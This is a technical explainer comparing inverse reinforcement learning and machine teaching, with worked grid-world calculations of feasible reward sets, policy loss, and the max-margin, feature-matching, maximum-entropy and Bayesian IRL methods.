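# Recovering an agent's reward function from demonstrations: inverse reinforcement learning and machine teaching compared

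## The two methods and the problem they share

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and machine teaching both deal with how an agent's goals relate to its actions. An agent can be a robot, a program, a person or an animal. A reward function assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in, and the agent acts to make the total of these numbers as large as it can over time. IRL infers the reward function from demonstrations, which are records of the agent's actions. In machine teaching, a teacher who already knows the reward function chooses the demonstrations from which a learner would infer it most quickly.

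*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) uses a map on which a driver who prefers roads through shaded areas travels to a fixed target from one of three starting points. An observer watches the route to infer what the driver cares about. From the first point, the driver follows the shaded road, which reveals the preference. A trip from the second point reveals nothing, and a trip from the third shows only that the driver prefers one length of road to another. The driver has the same preference and makes no mistakes on all three trips, so the difference lies entirely in whether the starting point offers a choice that depends on that preference. An observer who takes the trips as they come may wait a long time for a useful one, whereas a teacher who knows the preference can begin at the first point.

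### Rewards, policies and the cost of a wrong guess

The usual model for such a situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward R(s) for each state, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), which makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

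A policy π is a rule for acting: for every state it gives a probability to each action. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted total of reward that the agent can expect from there on:

V(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], with s₀ = s.

The Q-value does the same for a single action. It is the return from taking action a now and following the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γE[V(s′)].

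In every state, an optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q-value. When we observe an optimal agent's action, we can therefore infer that no other action available in that state has a higher Q-value.

Most research on teaching rewards also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w · φ(s). The term φ(s) is a list of numbers describing the state (for example, whether the square is shaded or is the target), and w is the list of weights the agent puts on them. Inferring the reward then means inferring w. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption unrestrictive because the features can be any function of the state. That is mathematically true, but in practice someone has to specify the features, and the reward can't represent a preference about something missing from the list.

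Feature counts are the expected discounted total of each feature along the way:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

Because the reward is linear in the features, the expected return of a policy is w · μ(π). It depends on how the environment works only through μ, and on what the agent wants only through w.

For example, suppose a driver at a fork can reach the target by a short road that crosses two unshaded squares or a long road that crosses three shaded ones. The trip ends at the target, and γ is 0.9. Counting from the first square after the fork, the short road has a feature count of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for "unshaded" and 0 for "shaded". The long road has 0 for "unshaded" and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 for "shaded". If the driver's weights are −2 for an unshaded square and −1 for a shaded one, the short road has a value of −3.8 and the long road −2.71, so the driver takes the long road.

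Now let a learner guess the weights and act on the guess. Policy loss is the return that the learner gives up, measured by the true reward:

Loss(w, ŵ) = w · (μ(π) − μ(π̂)),

where ŵ is the guess, π is the best policy under the true weights and π̂ the best policy under the guessed ones. A learner who believes that all squares cost 1 takes the short road, and its policy loss is 3.8 − 2.71 = 1.09. A learner who believes that unshaded squares cost 3 and shaded ones 1 has the weights wrong too, but it takes the long road and loses nothing.

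This is why the field mostly scores learners by policy loss and not by the distance between the guessed reward and the true one. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave an early example, an algorithm whose policy comes close to the expert's performance even though the algorithm may never recover the expert's reward. This is possible because, for any w of length at most 1, the loss cannot exceed ε if the two policies' feature counts lie within ε of each other. But policy loss refers to one environment, and two rewards that lead to the same behaviour at this fork may lead to different behaviour at another.

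### Inferring a reward versus copying the actions

Reinforcement learning takes a reward function and finds a policy that earns high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes behaviour and finds the reward function behind it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where the task is to recover the reward function that an agent optimises from its observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. They treated the easy case, in which the observer knows the agent's entire policy, and the realistic one, in which the observer has only a finite set of recorded trajectories. In both cases, they found that a large set of reward functions fits any one behaviour, which makes it hard to identify the right one.

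They also named two uses. One is to pass on a skill, since a machine that has inferred an expert's reward can work out its own way of earning it. The other is to find out what a natural system is optimising. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give the foraging of bees and the singing of songbirds as examples. With the bees, the aim is to learn the reward itself, not to copy the policy.

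For passing on a skill there is a cheaper option, which is to copy. Imitation learning fits a rule from states to actions directly to the expert's recorded choices, as one would fit any other prediction problem, and never asks what the choices were for. (Usage varies. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, use "imitation learning" for IRL and copying together and call the copying kind behaviour cloning, while Cakmak and Lopes speak of direct policy learning. Here imitation learning means copying alone.)

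In the textbook's example, a robot must learn to drive across a city quickly from some of an expert's routes. Imitation learning may teach it to turn right at a certain junction, which does not help at junctions the expert never visited. With IRL, the robot may learn that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which it can apply anywhere in the city. Small errors also compound when the robot copies the expert, because they carry it into states that the expert's records do not cover, where it makes more errors. Even a perfect copy may be the wrong policy if the robot's body differs from the expert's.

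Copying is simple and often effective, and it avoids the usual loop of IRL, in which every new guess at the reward requires finding a new policy. The case for IRL therefore rests on how well a reward transfers to new environments. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in how actions turn out, probably makes a learned policy unusable but leaves the reward function as transferable as before. This is right for the true reward but too optimistic for an inferred one. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, point out that demonstrations from a single environment mix information about the reward with the particulars of that environment, so the inferred reward frequently fails in a new one.

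### Choosing data for a learner

*Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) defines machine teaching for learning in general, not just for rewards, as the problem of finding the best training set for leading a given learning algorithm to a given target. A teacher who already knows the target may still need to find such a set, because knowing something is not enough to transfer it to a learner. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a geologist who can tell igneous rock from sedimentary but cannot place that ability in a student's head, and so has to choose which rocks to show. In its other example, an attacker who knows how a spam filter updates itself solves a teaching problem by designing emails that shift the filter's threshold.

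The same overview uses a threshold problem to show how much choosing the training examples can help. A learner has to find a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. Each example is a point in that interval, labeled by whether it lies below the threshold.

- If the points arrive at random, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 of them, because n random points leave gaps of about 1/n and the threshold could be anywhere inside its gap.
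- If the learner may choose which points to ask about, it can halve the remaining interval each time, and about 10 questions are enough.
- A teacher who knows the threshold needs two points, one just below it and one just above, no more than 0.001 apart. Two would still do if the required precision were a millionth.

Zhu and colleagues write the general problem in a constrained form. Find the training set D that has the

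minimum TeachingCost(D), subject to TeachingRisk(θ̂) ≤ ε, where θ̂ = MachineLearning(D).

The cost is often just the number of examples, though a teacher can assign a higher cost to an example that is dangerous to set up or hard for a person to understand. The risk measures how far the learner's conclusion θ̂ falls short of what the teacher wanted, and ε is the largest shortfall the teacher will accept. The last clause is unusual because it puts a whole learning algorithm inside the teacher's problem, so the teacher has to predict what the learner will conclude from each candidate set.

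If the teacher wrongly predicts how the learner will respond to an example, the learner can end up with the wrong answer. The overview calculates the error for a learner that fits a line through the origin but pulls the slope toward zero. The teacher aims to convey a slope of 1 and assumes the pull has strength 1, so it shows the single point (1, 2), deliberately placed above the target line. A learner with that pull arrives at a slope of exactly 1. If the pull has strength 2 instead, the same point produces a slope of 2/3.

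An older line of theory avoids this dependence by asking more of the data. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, whose journal version appeared in 1995, considered a teacher who must convey one concept out of a known class C, where a concept is a rule that labels each item positive or negative. A sequence of labelled items teaches a concept c if c is the only member of the class that agrees with all the labels. The teaching dimension of the class is the length of the shortest such sequence for the concept that needs the most:

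TD(C) = max over c in C of (min length of a sequence that teaches c).

The sequence has to work on every learner that chooses a concept consistent with the labels. Goldman and Kearns imposed this requirement to rule out collusion, such as an agreement that showing the fifth item means "the fifth concept". Such an agreement would make any class teachable with one example, so the number of examples needed would be uninformative. Zhu and colleagues recover the teaching dimension as a special case of their constrained form, in which the cost is the number of examples and the risk is zero if only the target is consistent with them and infinite otherwise.

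Goldman and Kearns also describe a class that contrasts with the threshold example. One concept labels every item positive, and each of the others labels exactly one item negative. The teacher can teach any of the others by showing only its negative item. To teach the all-positive concept, the teacher must show every item, since each example rules out only one rival. Choosing the examples then saves only the repeats that random sampling would produce. Without the all-positive concept, the teaching dimension of the class falls to 1. So the gain from choosing data can be very large or close to zero, depending on the target and on what the learner might confuse it with.

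### One problem inside the other

Brown and Niekum put the two methods together by making IRL the learner in the teaching problem. The teacher knows the true weights w and looks for the demonstrations D that have the

minimum TeachingCost(D), subject to Loss(w, ŵ) ≤ ε, where ŵ = IRL(D).

The teaching cost is the number of state-action pairs or whole trajectories. When ε is zero, the learner's policy must be as good as the teacher's. Policy loss replaces the general teaching risk because infinitely many rewards lead to the same optimal policy, so usually no set of demonstrations would let the learner recover w exactly.

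IRL and machine teaching solve different problems. IRL infers a reward from demonstrations, and machine teaching does the reverse, producing demonstrations for a given reward. To do this, it needs some model of how IRL will interpret those demonstrations.

| | Inverse reinforcement learning | Machine teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the reward | The demonstrator; the learner has to infer it | The teacher, from the start |
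| Who chooses the data | Nobody in particular; the learner takes what the demonstrator happens to do | The teacher |
| What comes out | A reward, and from it a policy | A small set of demonstrations |
| What it is for | Passing skills to machines; finding out what people and animals are optimising | Training a learner with few demonstrations; showing people how a robot behaves; measuring how hard a task is to teach |

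The learner in the right-hand column can also be a person. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) reverses the usual roles by teaching a robot's behaviour to a person, whose reasoning it models as IRL. Whether people reason this way is an empirical question, and the method depends on it just as the line-fitting teacher depended on knowing the pull.

Active IRL falls between the two columns. The learner does not know the reward but can choose the states in which it sees a demonstration, which corresponds to the ten questions in the threshold example. Machine teaching is useful here even when no teacher is available, because we should not expect a learner that chooses its own questions to need fewer demonstrations than a teacher who already knows the reward. Brown and Niekum therefore use the number of well-chosen teaching demonstrations as an approximate lower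 bound on the number of questions an active learner needs.

The threshold example suggests that a learner could need hundreds of times fewer examples when someone chooses them than when it only observes, but a teacher has less freedom in choosing demonstrations than labelled points. An honest teacher's demonstrations must follow the optimal policy, so often the teacher can choose only where they start. Cakmak and Lopes tested the effect of this choice on two small maps with three features. To do similarly well, their learner needed about 16 times as many demonstrations from random starting points as from chosen ones on two of the tasks, and about 8 times as many on the other two. Random starting points only approximate ordinary observation, since a real driver leaves from home most mornings and an observer may see the same uninformative trip many times.

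People also make such choices without an algorithm's help. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) compared people performing a task with people trying to teach it, and found that the teachers changed their behaviour in the ways a model of deliberate teaching predicts. Standard IRL algorithms learned better from the teachers' demonstrations, even though these algorithms don't account for whether the demonstrator is trying to teach.

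## What one demonstrated action says about the reward

How much a demonstration reveals about the reward depends on what a learner can infer from each of its state-action pairs.

### From a choice to an inequality

If an optimal agent takes action a in state s, then Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, b) for every other action b available there. When the reward is linear in the features, a Q-value is just the weights multiplied by a feature count,

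Q(s, a) = w · μ(s, a),

where μ(s, a) is the feature count of an agent that starts in s, takes a, and follows its policy from then on. Substituting this into the inequality gives

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every alternative b.

The only unknown here is w. When the driver at the fork takes the long road (2.71 for "shaded") instead of the short one (1.9 for "unshaded"), the learner can infer that

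2.71 × (weight of shaded) ≥ 1.9 × (weight of unshaded).

If both weights are negative, the penalty for an unshaded square must be at least 1.43 times the penalty for a shaded one. This rules out one learner's belief that all squares had the same penalty, but not the other's belief that the penalties were 3 for unshaded squares and 1 for shaded ones. The true penalties were 2 and 1.

We can picture w as a point in a space with one axis per feature. The points where w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) is zero form a flat surface through the origin, which is a line if there are two features and a plane if there are three. An agent whose w lies on this surface would be indifferent between a and b. The points that satisfy the inequality are those on the surface and on one side of it, a region called a half-space.

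Calculating μ(s, b) requires knowing what the agent would do after b, an action it did not take. A teacher who knows the whole policy can work this out, but a learner who has seen only a few demonstrations has to find the best continuation for each set of weights it considers.

### The rewards that remain

A single demonstrated state-action pair gives one half-space for each alternative action, and the true weights must lie in all of them. The feasible reward set is the intersection of the half-spaces from all the demonstrated pairs, so it contains every reward under which every demonstrated action is optimal. Adding a demonstration either shrinks this set or leaves it unchanged.

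A demonstration is efficient evidence because it involves many alternatives. Larian and colleagues compared demonstrations with other kinds of feedback on a small grid, including comparisons, in which a person says which of two trajectories is better. With five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible rewards, since each comparison adds only one inequality. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow the set further than demonstrations do, because they can rank two bad trajectories or two with different starting points, whereas a demonstration only places the best trajectory above others from the same start.

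The behavioural equivalence class uses the same inequalities but applies them to the agent's whole policy. It contains every w for which

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 in every state s, for every action a that the policy takes there and every alternative b.

The feasible reward set always contains this class, because a few demonstrations impose only some of the inequalities that the whole policy does. The two are equal once the demonstrations have imposed every inequality that matters. (Terms vary. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) uses "feasible set" for all the objectives that an expert may be optimising, given the expert's policy. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls two rewards behaviourally equivalent only if they lead to the same optimal policies in every possible task, which requires them to differ by a constant. The class here refers to one policy in one environment.)

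If each state has its own reward instead of a weighted sum of features, the condition takes the matrix form that *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* introduced:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R lists the reward of each state, and P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under always taking action a. The inverse (I − γP_π)⁻¹ equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, which adds up the expected discounted visits to each state, so multiplying it by R gives the value of every state under the policy. Multiplying these values by P_π − P_a gives the difference in expected next-state value between following the policy and taking action a.

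Doubling all the weights doesn't change whether the inequalities hold, so demonstrations from an optimal agent never reveal the scale of its reward. Setting w = 0 also satisfies every inequality, because both sides become zero. The all-zero reward therefore belongs to the behavioural equivalence class of every policy, since every action is optimal when the agent has nothing to gain or lose.

The all-zero reward is the simplest example of a degenerate reward, which makes the demonstrated behaviour optimal only because it makes quite different behaviour optimal too. Such a reward fits the data perfectly but is useless for choosing actions.

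### A grid with six cells

Brown and Niekum illustrate the class with a grid of two rows and three columns. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. The trip ends at the top left cell. The top middle cell is grey and the others, including the terminal one, are white. The weight of a white cell is w0, the weight of a grey cell is w1, and γ is 0.9. The agent follows this policy:

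| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | white, trip ends | grey, go left | white, go down |
| **Bottom** | white, go up | white, go left | white, go left |

From the top right, the agent could reach the end in two moves by crossing the grey cell. Instead it goes down and around, which takes four. The returns of the two routes, counting the starting cell, are:

- around: (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561)w0 = 4.0951w0
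- across: w0 + 0.9w1 + 0.81w0 = 1.81w0 + 0.9w1

Since the agent goes around, 4.0951w0 ≥ 1.81w0 + 0.9w1, which simplifies to w1 ≤ 2.539w0.

The agent could also have bumped into the wall and then gone around. That would have added one white cell to the start of the trip, for a return of w0 + 0.9 × 4.0951w0 = 4.6856w0. The agent did not do this, so 4.0951w0 ≥ 4.6856w0, which requires w0 ≤ 0. If w0 were positive, the agent would prolong the trip to collect more reward.

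There are five cells where the agent has to act and three alternatives in each, so the whole policy gives 15 inequalities. Twelve of them reduce to w0 ≤ 0. The remaining three are w1 ≤ 2.539w0 from the top right cell, w1 ≤ w0 from the bottom middle, and w1 ≤ 0.1w0 from the grey cell, where the agent could have bumped into the wall and stayed on grey. Because w0 is not positive, the inequality from the top right implies the other two. The behavioural equivalence class is therefore

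w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 2.539w0.

This means that white cells cost something or nothing, and a grey cell costs at least 2.539 times as much as a white one.

Suppose the learner doesn't know the policy and sees one demonstration, which starts in the bottom middle. The agent goes left and then up, though it could have gone up and then left, across the grey cell, in the same number of moves. The learner infers that 2.71w0 ≥ 1.81w0 + 0.9w1, or w1 ≤ w0, and also that w0 ≤ 0. So grey is no better than white, but they may well be equal.

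A demonstration that starts in the top right cell ends with the same two moves. It also includes the move down from that cell, where avoiding grey takes two extra moves. This one demonstration gives both inequalities of the full class, so the learner gains nothing more from seeing the rest of the policy.

The weaker demonstration can lead the learner to choose a worse route. Suppose the true weights are (−1, −4), with white first, and the learner settles on (−1, −2). These weights fit the demonstration from the bottom middle, because −2 is less than −1, but they lie outside the behavioural equivalence class, because −2 is greater than −2.539. From the top right, the learner calculates a return of −1.81 − 1.8 = −3.61 for going across and −4.10 for going around, so it goes across. Under the true weights, going across has a return of −1.81 − 3.6 = −5.41, which is worse than the −4.10 for going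 around.

In the other cells, this learner acts as the demonstrator would. If trips start equally often in each of the five cells, its policy loss is about 0.26, all of it from the one cell the demonstration missed. Tests that start only in the bottom row would not reveal this error.

### Why belonging to the class is not enough

A learner can have weights in the behavioural equivalence class of the teacher's policy and still have nonzero policy loss, as an example in the six-cell grid shows. This contradicts Proposition 1, in which Brown and Niekum claim that the policy loss is zero for any weights in that class, provided the reward is not the same in every state.

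Take the weights (0, −1), under which white cells cost nothing and grey cells cost 1. They are in the class, since 0 ≤ 0 and −1 ≤ 2.539 × 0. The reward is not constant either, since it differs between white and grey cells. But an agent with these weights has no reason to finish the trip. Any route that stays off the grey cell has a return of 0, and no route does better. Going around to the terminal cell is optimal, and so is wandering over the white cells forever. By the true weights of (−1, −4), endless wandering has a return of

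−1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10,

compared with −4.10 for the teacher's route from the top right. From the bottom left, where the teacher's policy has a return of −1.9, the loss is even larger.

Brown and Niekum assume that an optimal policy which mixes actions gives equal probability to all the optimal ones. An agent that breaks ties this way would eventually reach the terminal cell, but solving for the values of its random walk gives a true return of about −8.78 from the top right, still more than twice as bad as the teacher's.

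The proposition fails because the definition of the class guarantees only that the teacher's policy is *an* optimal policy under the learner's weights. Policy loss depends on the policy the learner follows, which may be a different optimal one. Excluding constant rewards rules out the case where all policies tie, but some policies can still tie.

These cases lie on the boundary of the class, where at least one inequality holds with equality. The weights (0, −1) are on the edge where w0 = 0. On the other edge, the weights (−1, −2.539) make the two routes from the top right equally good, so a learner with these weights may cross the grey cell and get a true return of −5.41.

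Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, make the same point about a similar grid. Niekum is also among the authors. They want a short test that a person could give a robot to check that its policy is optimal under the person's reward, and they note that neither the all-zero reward nor one that gives white cells zero would guarantee this, although both are in the class. Their solution is to require a strict inequality,

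w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) > 0,

whenever a is optimal and b is not under the person's reward. They prove that every policy that is optimal for a robot whose weights pass this test is also optimal for the person. The test ignores genuine ties. If two roads are equally good for the person, it doesn't matter which one the robot takes. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has a related result for tasks of fixed length: if every action that the expert avoids is strictly worse than those it takes, the expert's policy is the only optimal one.

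In the grid, the strict version is w0 < 0 and w1 < 2.539w0. A learner whose weights satisfy both inequalities will always follow the teacher's route. A learner on the boundary will follow it only if ties are broken in favour of the teacher's actions, either by chance or by a tie-breaking rule.

How much this matters depends on how the learner picks its weights. A learner that drew weights at random from the whole class would almost never land on the boundary, because it is infinitely thin, but many methods do not draw at random. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that a linear-programming solver, which searches a region bounded by linear inequalities for the best point, may return a degenerate reward depending on its objective or how it breaks ties. They scale rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1, which rules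 out the all-zero reward but still permits a constant one. One of their remedies is to require that actions nobody demonstrated be strictly worse, which is close to choosing a reward from the interior of the set.

Sometimes the set of weights consistent with the demonstrations has no interior to choose from. Suppose the learner's features leave out colour, so every cell in the grid has the same weight w. The agent's refusal to bump into walls still implies w ≤ 0, but its detour from the top right now implies 4.0951w ≥ 2.71w, so w ≥ 0. Only w = 0 satisfies both. The learner cannot explain the detour because its features do not represent what the agent was avoiding.

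*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) proves a general result of this kind for environments where rewards and transitions are both linear in the features. If no flat surface separates the features of the expert's actions from those of the actions it avoids, the feasible set contains only the all-zero reward. This outcome is easy to recognise, and it suggests that the feature list is wrong or that the agent does not act optimally.

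Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give each state its own reward and classify all finite problems by this geometry. They plot the coefficients of the rewards in each inequality as a single point.

- If the points surround the origin, only the all-zero reward makes the policy optimal.
- If the origin is on the edge of the region that the points span, other rewards do so too, but each of them leaves at least one tie.
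- If the origin is outside that region, infinitely many rewards make the policy optimal, and some of them make it strictly better than every alternative.

The differences matter most when the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities from data. Small errors shift the points, and if the origin is on the edge, even a tiny shift can move it inside or outside. Komanduru and Honorio find that no finite amount of data is enough in that case. When the origin is outside, the number of samples their method needs grows as 1/β², where β is a margin by which some reward of fixed size can separate the policy's actions from all the others.

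### What makes a pair informative

The 12 inequalities in the grid that reduce to w0 ≤ 0 come from alternatives such as bumping into a wall or turning back. Once the learner knows that the reward for white cells isn't positive, it learns nothing more from seeing the agent reject these alternatives. The agent's moves in the bottom left and bottom right cells are optimal but yield only this inequality. The move down from the top right also constrains the reward for grey, because crossing the grey cell would have been better if its penalty were slightly smaller.

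A state-action pair is informative if the agent rejected an action that would have been better under some weights the learner still considers possible. Cakmak and Lopes draw the same conclusion from the demonstrations their teaching algorithm selects, in which the demonstrator chooses between real alternatives.

How much an action reveals also depends on how attractive the alternative was. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) treats each half-space as a piece of knowledge about a trade-off between features. In its example, a delivery robot has reward weights proportional to −3 for crossing mud, 3.5 for recharging its battery and −1 for each action. Without discounting, if the robot avoids mud when this takes no extra actions, the learner can infer only that mud carries no positive reward. If the robot makes a detour of two extra actions, the penalty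 for mud must be at least that of two actions. If it then crosses mud somewhere else because the detour would take four extra actions, the penalty must be at most that of four actions. The true penalty is equal to that of three actions.

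## How inverse reinforcement learning settles on one reward

Demonstrations narrow the possible rewards to a feasible set, but a learner needs a single reward to plan with. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) observe that most methods, including the popular ones, pick an arbitrary reward from this set and treat it as the true one. The classic algorithms differ in the assumption they add to the demonstrations to pick a reward.

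### The widest margin

Ng and Russell's paper of 2000 chose the reward that makes the demonstrator's actions better than the alternatives by as much as possible. In each state they took the gap in Q-value between the demonstrated action and the next-best one, and they added up the gaps:

maximise Σₛ [Q(s, π(s)) − max over b ≠ π(s) of Q(s, b)] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|,

subject to every inequality that the policy implies, and to |R(s)| ≤ Rmax in every state.

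The ceiling Rmax is necessary because doubling the reward doubles all the gaps. The λ term penalizes large rewards, so the rewards in the solution tend to be zero wherever possible. Once the policy is fixed, every Q-value is linear in R, so a linear-programming solver can find the solution.

On the six-cell grid, with weights limited to 1 in size and λ set to zero, the program returns about −0.394 for white and −1 for grey. These weights are exactly on the edge of the behavioural equivalence class, so a learner using them may wrongly cross the grey cell. Raising the penalty for white by 0.1 widens the gaps in the other four cells by 0.37 in total and narrows the gap in the top right by only 0.23, so the program raises the penalty until the top-right gap is zero.

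Adding a penalty on the reward's size, weighted by λ, changes the result. When λ is between about 0.29 and 0.53, the program returns (−0.313, −1), which makes the demonstrated action strictly best in all five cells. Above 0.53, it returns the all-zero reward. Ng and Russell suggested raising λ to just below the point where the reward becomes zero, which works here but isn't guaranteed to work in every case. The objective is a heuristic, and they gave no reason to think that real agents have rewards with wide margins.

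The program also requires the demonstrator's whole policy. When only recorded trips were available, Ng and Russell compared the demonstrator's return with the return of each policy found so far, and doubled the difference whenever the demonstrator's was lower.

### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng gave up on finding the right reward and aimed for the demonstrator's performance. Their algorithm has four steps.

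1. Estimate the demonstrator's feature counts by averaging over the recorded trips.
2. Start a list of policies with any policy at all.
3. Find weights of length at most 1 under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the widest margin.
4. If that margin is below a chosen ε, stop. Otherwise compute the best policy for these weights, add it to the list and return to step 3.

On the grid, suppose that every trip starts in the top right and that the first policy on the list crosses the grey cell. The demonstrator's feature counts are 4.10 for white and 0 for grey, and the first policy's are 1.81 and 0.9. The demonstrator spends more time on white, so the weights that give it the widest margin over the first policy are (0.93, −0.37), which reward white cells. The best policy under these weights wanders over white cells forever and has a white count of 10. The next weights must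 make the demonstrator score higher than both policies, which gives (−0.11, −0.99). The best policy under the new weights goes around the grey cell and finishes, as the demonstrator does, so the algorithm stops.

The policy loss is zero, but the learner's estimated penalty for grey is 9.1 times the penalty for white, when the true ratio is 4. The estimate depends on which two policies happened to be on the list. In larger problems, often no single policy on the list matches the demonstrator, and the guarantee then covers only a random mixture of them. A mixture can match the demonstrator's averages even if each policy in it behaves unlike the demonstrator.

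### Maximum entropy

Many policies and many weights can produce the same feature counts. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues resolved this ambiguity with the principle of maximum entropy. Among the distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrator's feature counts, they chose the most random one because it adds no other assumption. In a deterministic environment, this makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its return.

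Where outcomes are uncertain, that version has a flaw. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the entropy of a trajectory into a part from the agent's choices and a part from the environment's transitions. Maximising the sum favours actions with unpredictable outcomes, even risky ones. Ziebart's version of 2010, maximum causal entropy IRL, keeps only the part from the choices:

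maximise E[−Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ)], subject to μ(π) = μ(demonstrator).

To solve this, the learner puts a price on each feature's mismatch, and the prices turn out to be the reward weights. It then repeats two steps. It computes the policy that maximises return plus entropy under the current weights, and it moves the weights in the direction of the remaining mismatch:

w ← w + η(μ(demonstrator) − μ(π)), where η is a small step size.

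If the demonstrator crosses more shaded squares than the learner's policy does, the weight on shade goes up.

The policy in this procedure has an explicit form. Suppose an agent picks probabilities q to maximise Σ q(a)x(a) − Σ q(a) log q(a), where x(a) is the value of action a. Setting the derivative equal for all actions makes x(a) − log q(a) the same constant for each, so q(a) is proportional to exp(x(a)), and the maximum is log Σ exp(x(a)). Applying this in every state gives

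π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), with V(s) = log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)),

where Q(s, a) = R(s) + γE[V(s′)] as before, but with this "soft" V.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that econometricians had already been using an equivalent model. In their version, the agent always takes the best action, but each action's value includes a random bonus that only the agent can see. If these bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, the two models give identical choice probabilities. We therefore cannot tell from recorded behaviour whether the agent picked a worse-looking action by mistake or because of a bonus we could not see.

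This model is practical because it gives every action a nonzero probability, so one mistake by the demonstrator does not leave the all-zero reward as the only explanation. Gleave and Toyer also report that methods built on it had scaled to simulated robots with continuous movements. These methods still return a single reward and do not indicate how many other rewards would have fit the demonstrations.

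### Bayesian inference

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir kept all the possible rewards in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) and gave each one a probability. The learner starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives each reward before seeing any data. It multiplies this by the likelihood, which is the probability of the demonstrations under that reward, and rescales the results to get the posterior.

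A likelihood requires a behavioural model, meaning an assumption about how a reward produces behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir assumed a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator:

P(a | s, w) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s, b)).

Q* is the Q-value when the agent acts optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. At β = 0, the agent chooses at random.

Take the top right cell of the grid and compare the true weights (−1, −4) with the rival (−1, −2), under which crossing the grey cell is best. The Q-values are:

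| Action | Under (−1, −4) | Under (−1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Down, to go around | −4.10 | −4.10 |
| Left, across grey | −5.41 | −3.61 |
| Up or right, into the wall | −4.69 each | −4.25 each |

The value of going around doesn't change, but its competitors improve when grey is cheaper. Observing one move down therefore favours the true weights, by an amount that depends on β:

| β | P(down) under (−1, −4) | P(down) under (−1, −2) | Odds for (−1, −4) |
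|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 12 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 129 to 1 |

As β grows, the likelihood approaches the half-space constraint, which rules out the rival reward. At β = 1 the same observation is weak evidence, because a demonstrator this erratic might well have moved down by accident.

Since Q* scales linearly with the reward, doubling β has the same effect as doubling the weights, and the data can determine only the product of the two. A learner that fixes β too low will infer rewards that are too large.

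The posterior has no closed-form formula except in the smallest problems, so Ramachandran and Amir sampled from it. Their algorithm takes a random walk through the possible rewards. At each step it proposes a small change, recomputes the Q-values, and is more likely to accept the change if it raises the posterior. To act, the learner can plan with the average of the sampled rewards. This minimises its expected policy loss, because the return of any policy is linear in the reward. Recomputing the Q-values at every step takes a lot of computation, and Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that Bayesian IRL had worked only in fairly simple environments.

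Bayesian and maximum causal entropy IRL both use exponentials of Q-values, but the same reward weights produce different behavior in each. The maximum-entropy agent's objective includes a bonus for randomness. An even choice among four actions adds log 4 ≈ 1.39, which outweighs the penalty of 1 for a white cell under weights (−1, −4), so the agent prefers wandering to finishing. In the bottom left cell, right next to the end, it steps into the end only about 2% of the time, compared with 48% for the Boltzmann-rational agent at β = 1. A reward fitted under one model can therefore predict behavior badly under the other.

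### Counting the evidence

Likelihood methods usually treat demonstrations as independent samples of the expert's behaviour, as Kang's notes do. Under that assumption, seeing the move down from the top right five times instead of once raises the odds at β = 1 from 1.8 to 1 to about 20 to 1. But if a driver takes the same road every morning out of habit, five trips provide much less evidence than five independent choices would. A learner that only keeps track of inequalities gains nothing from repeats of the same move.

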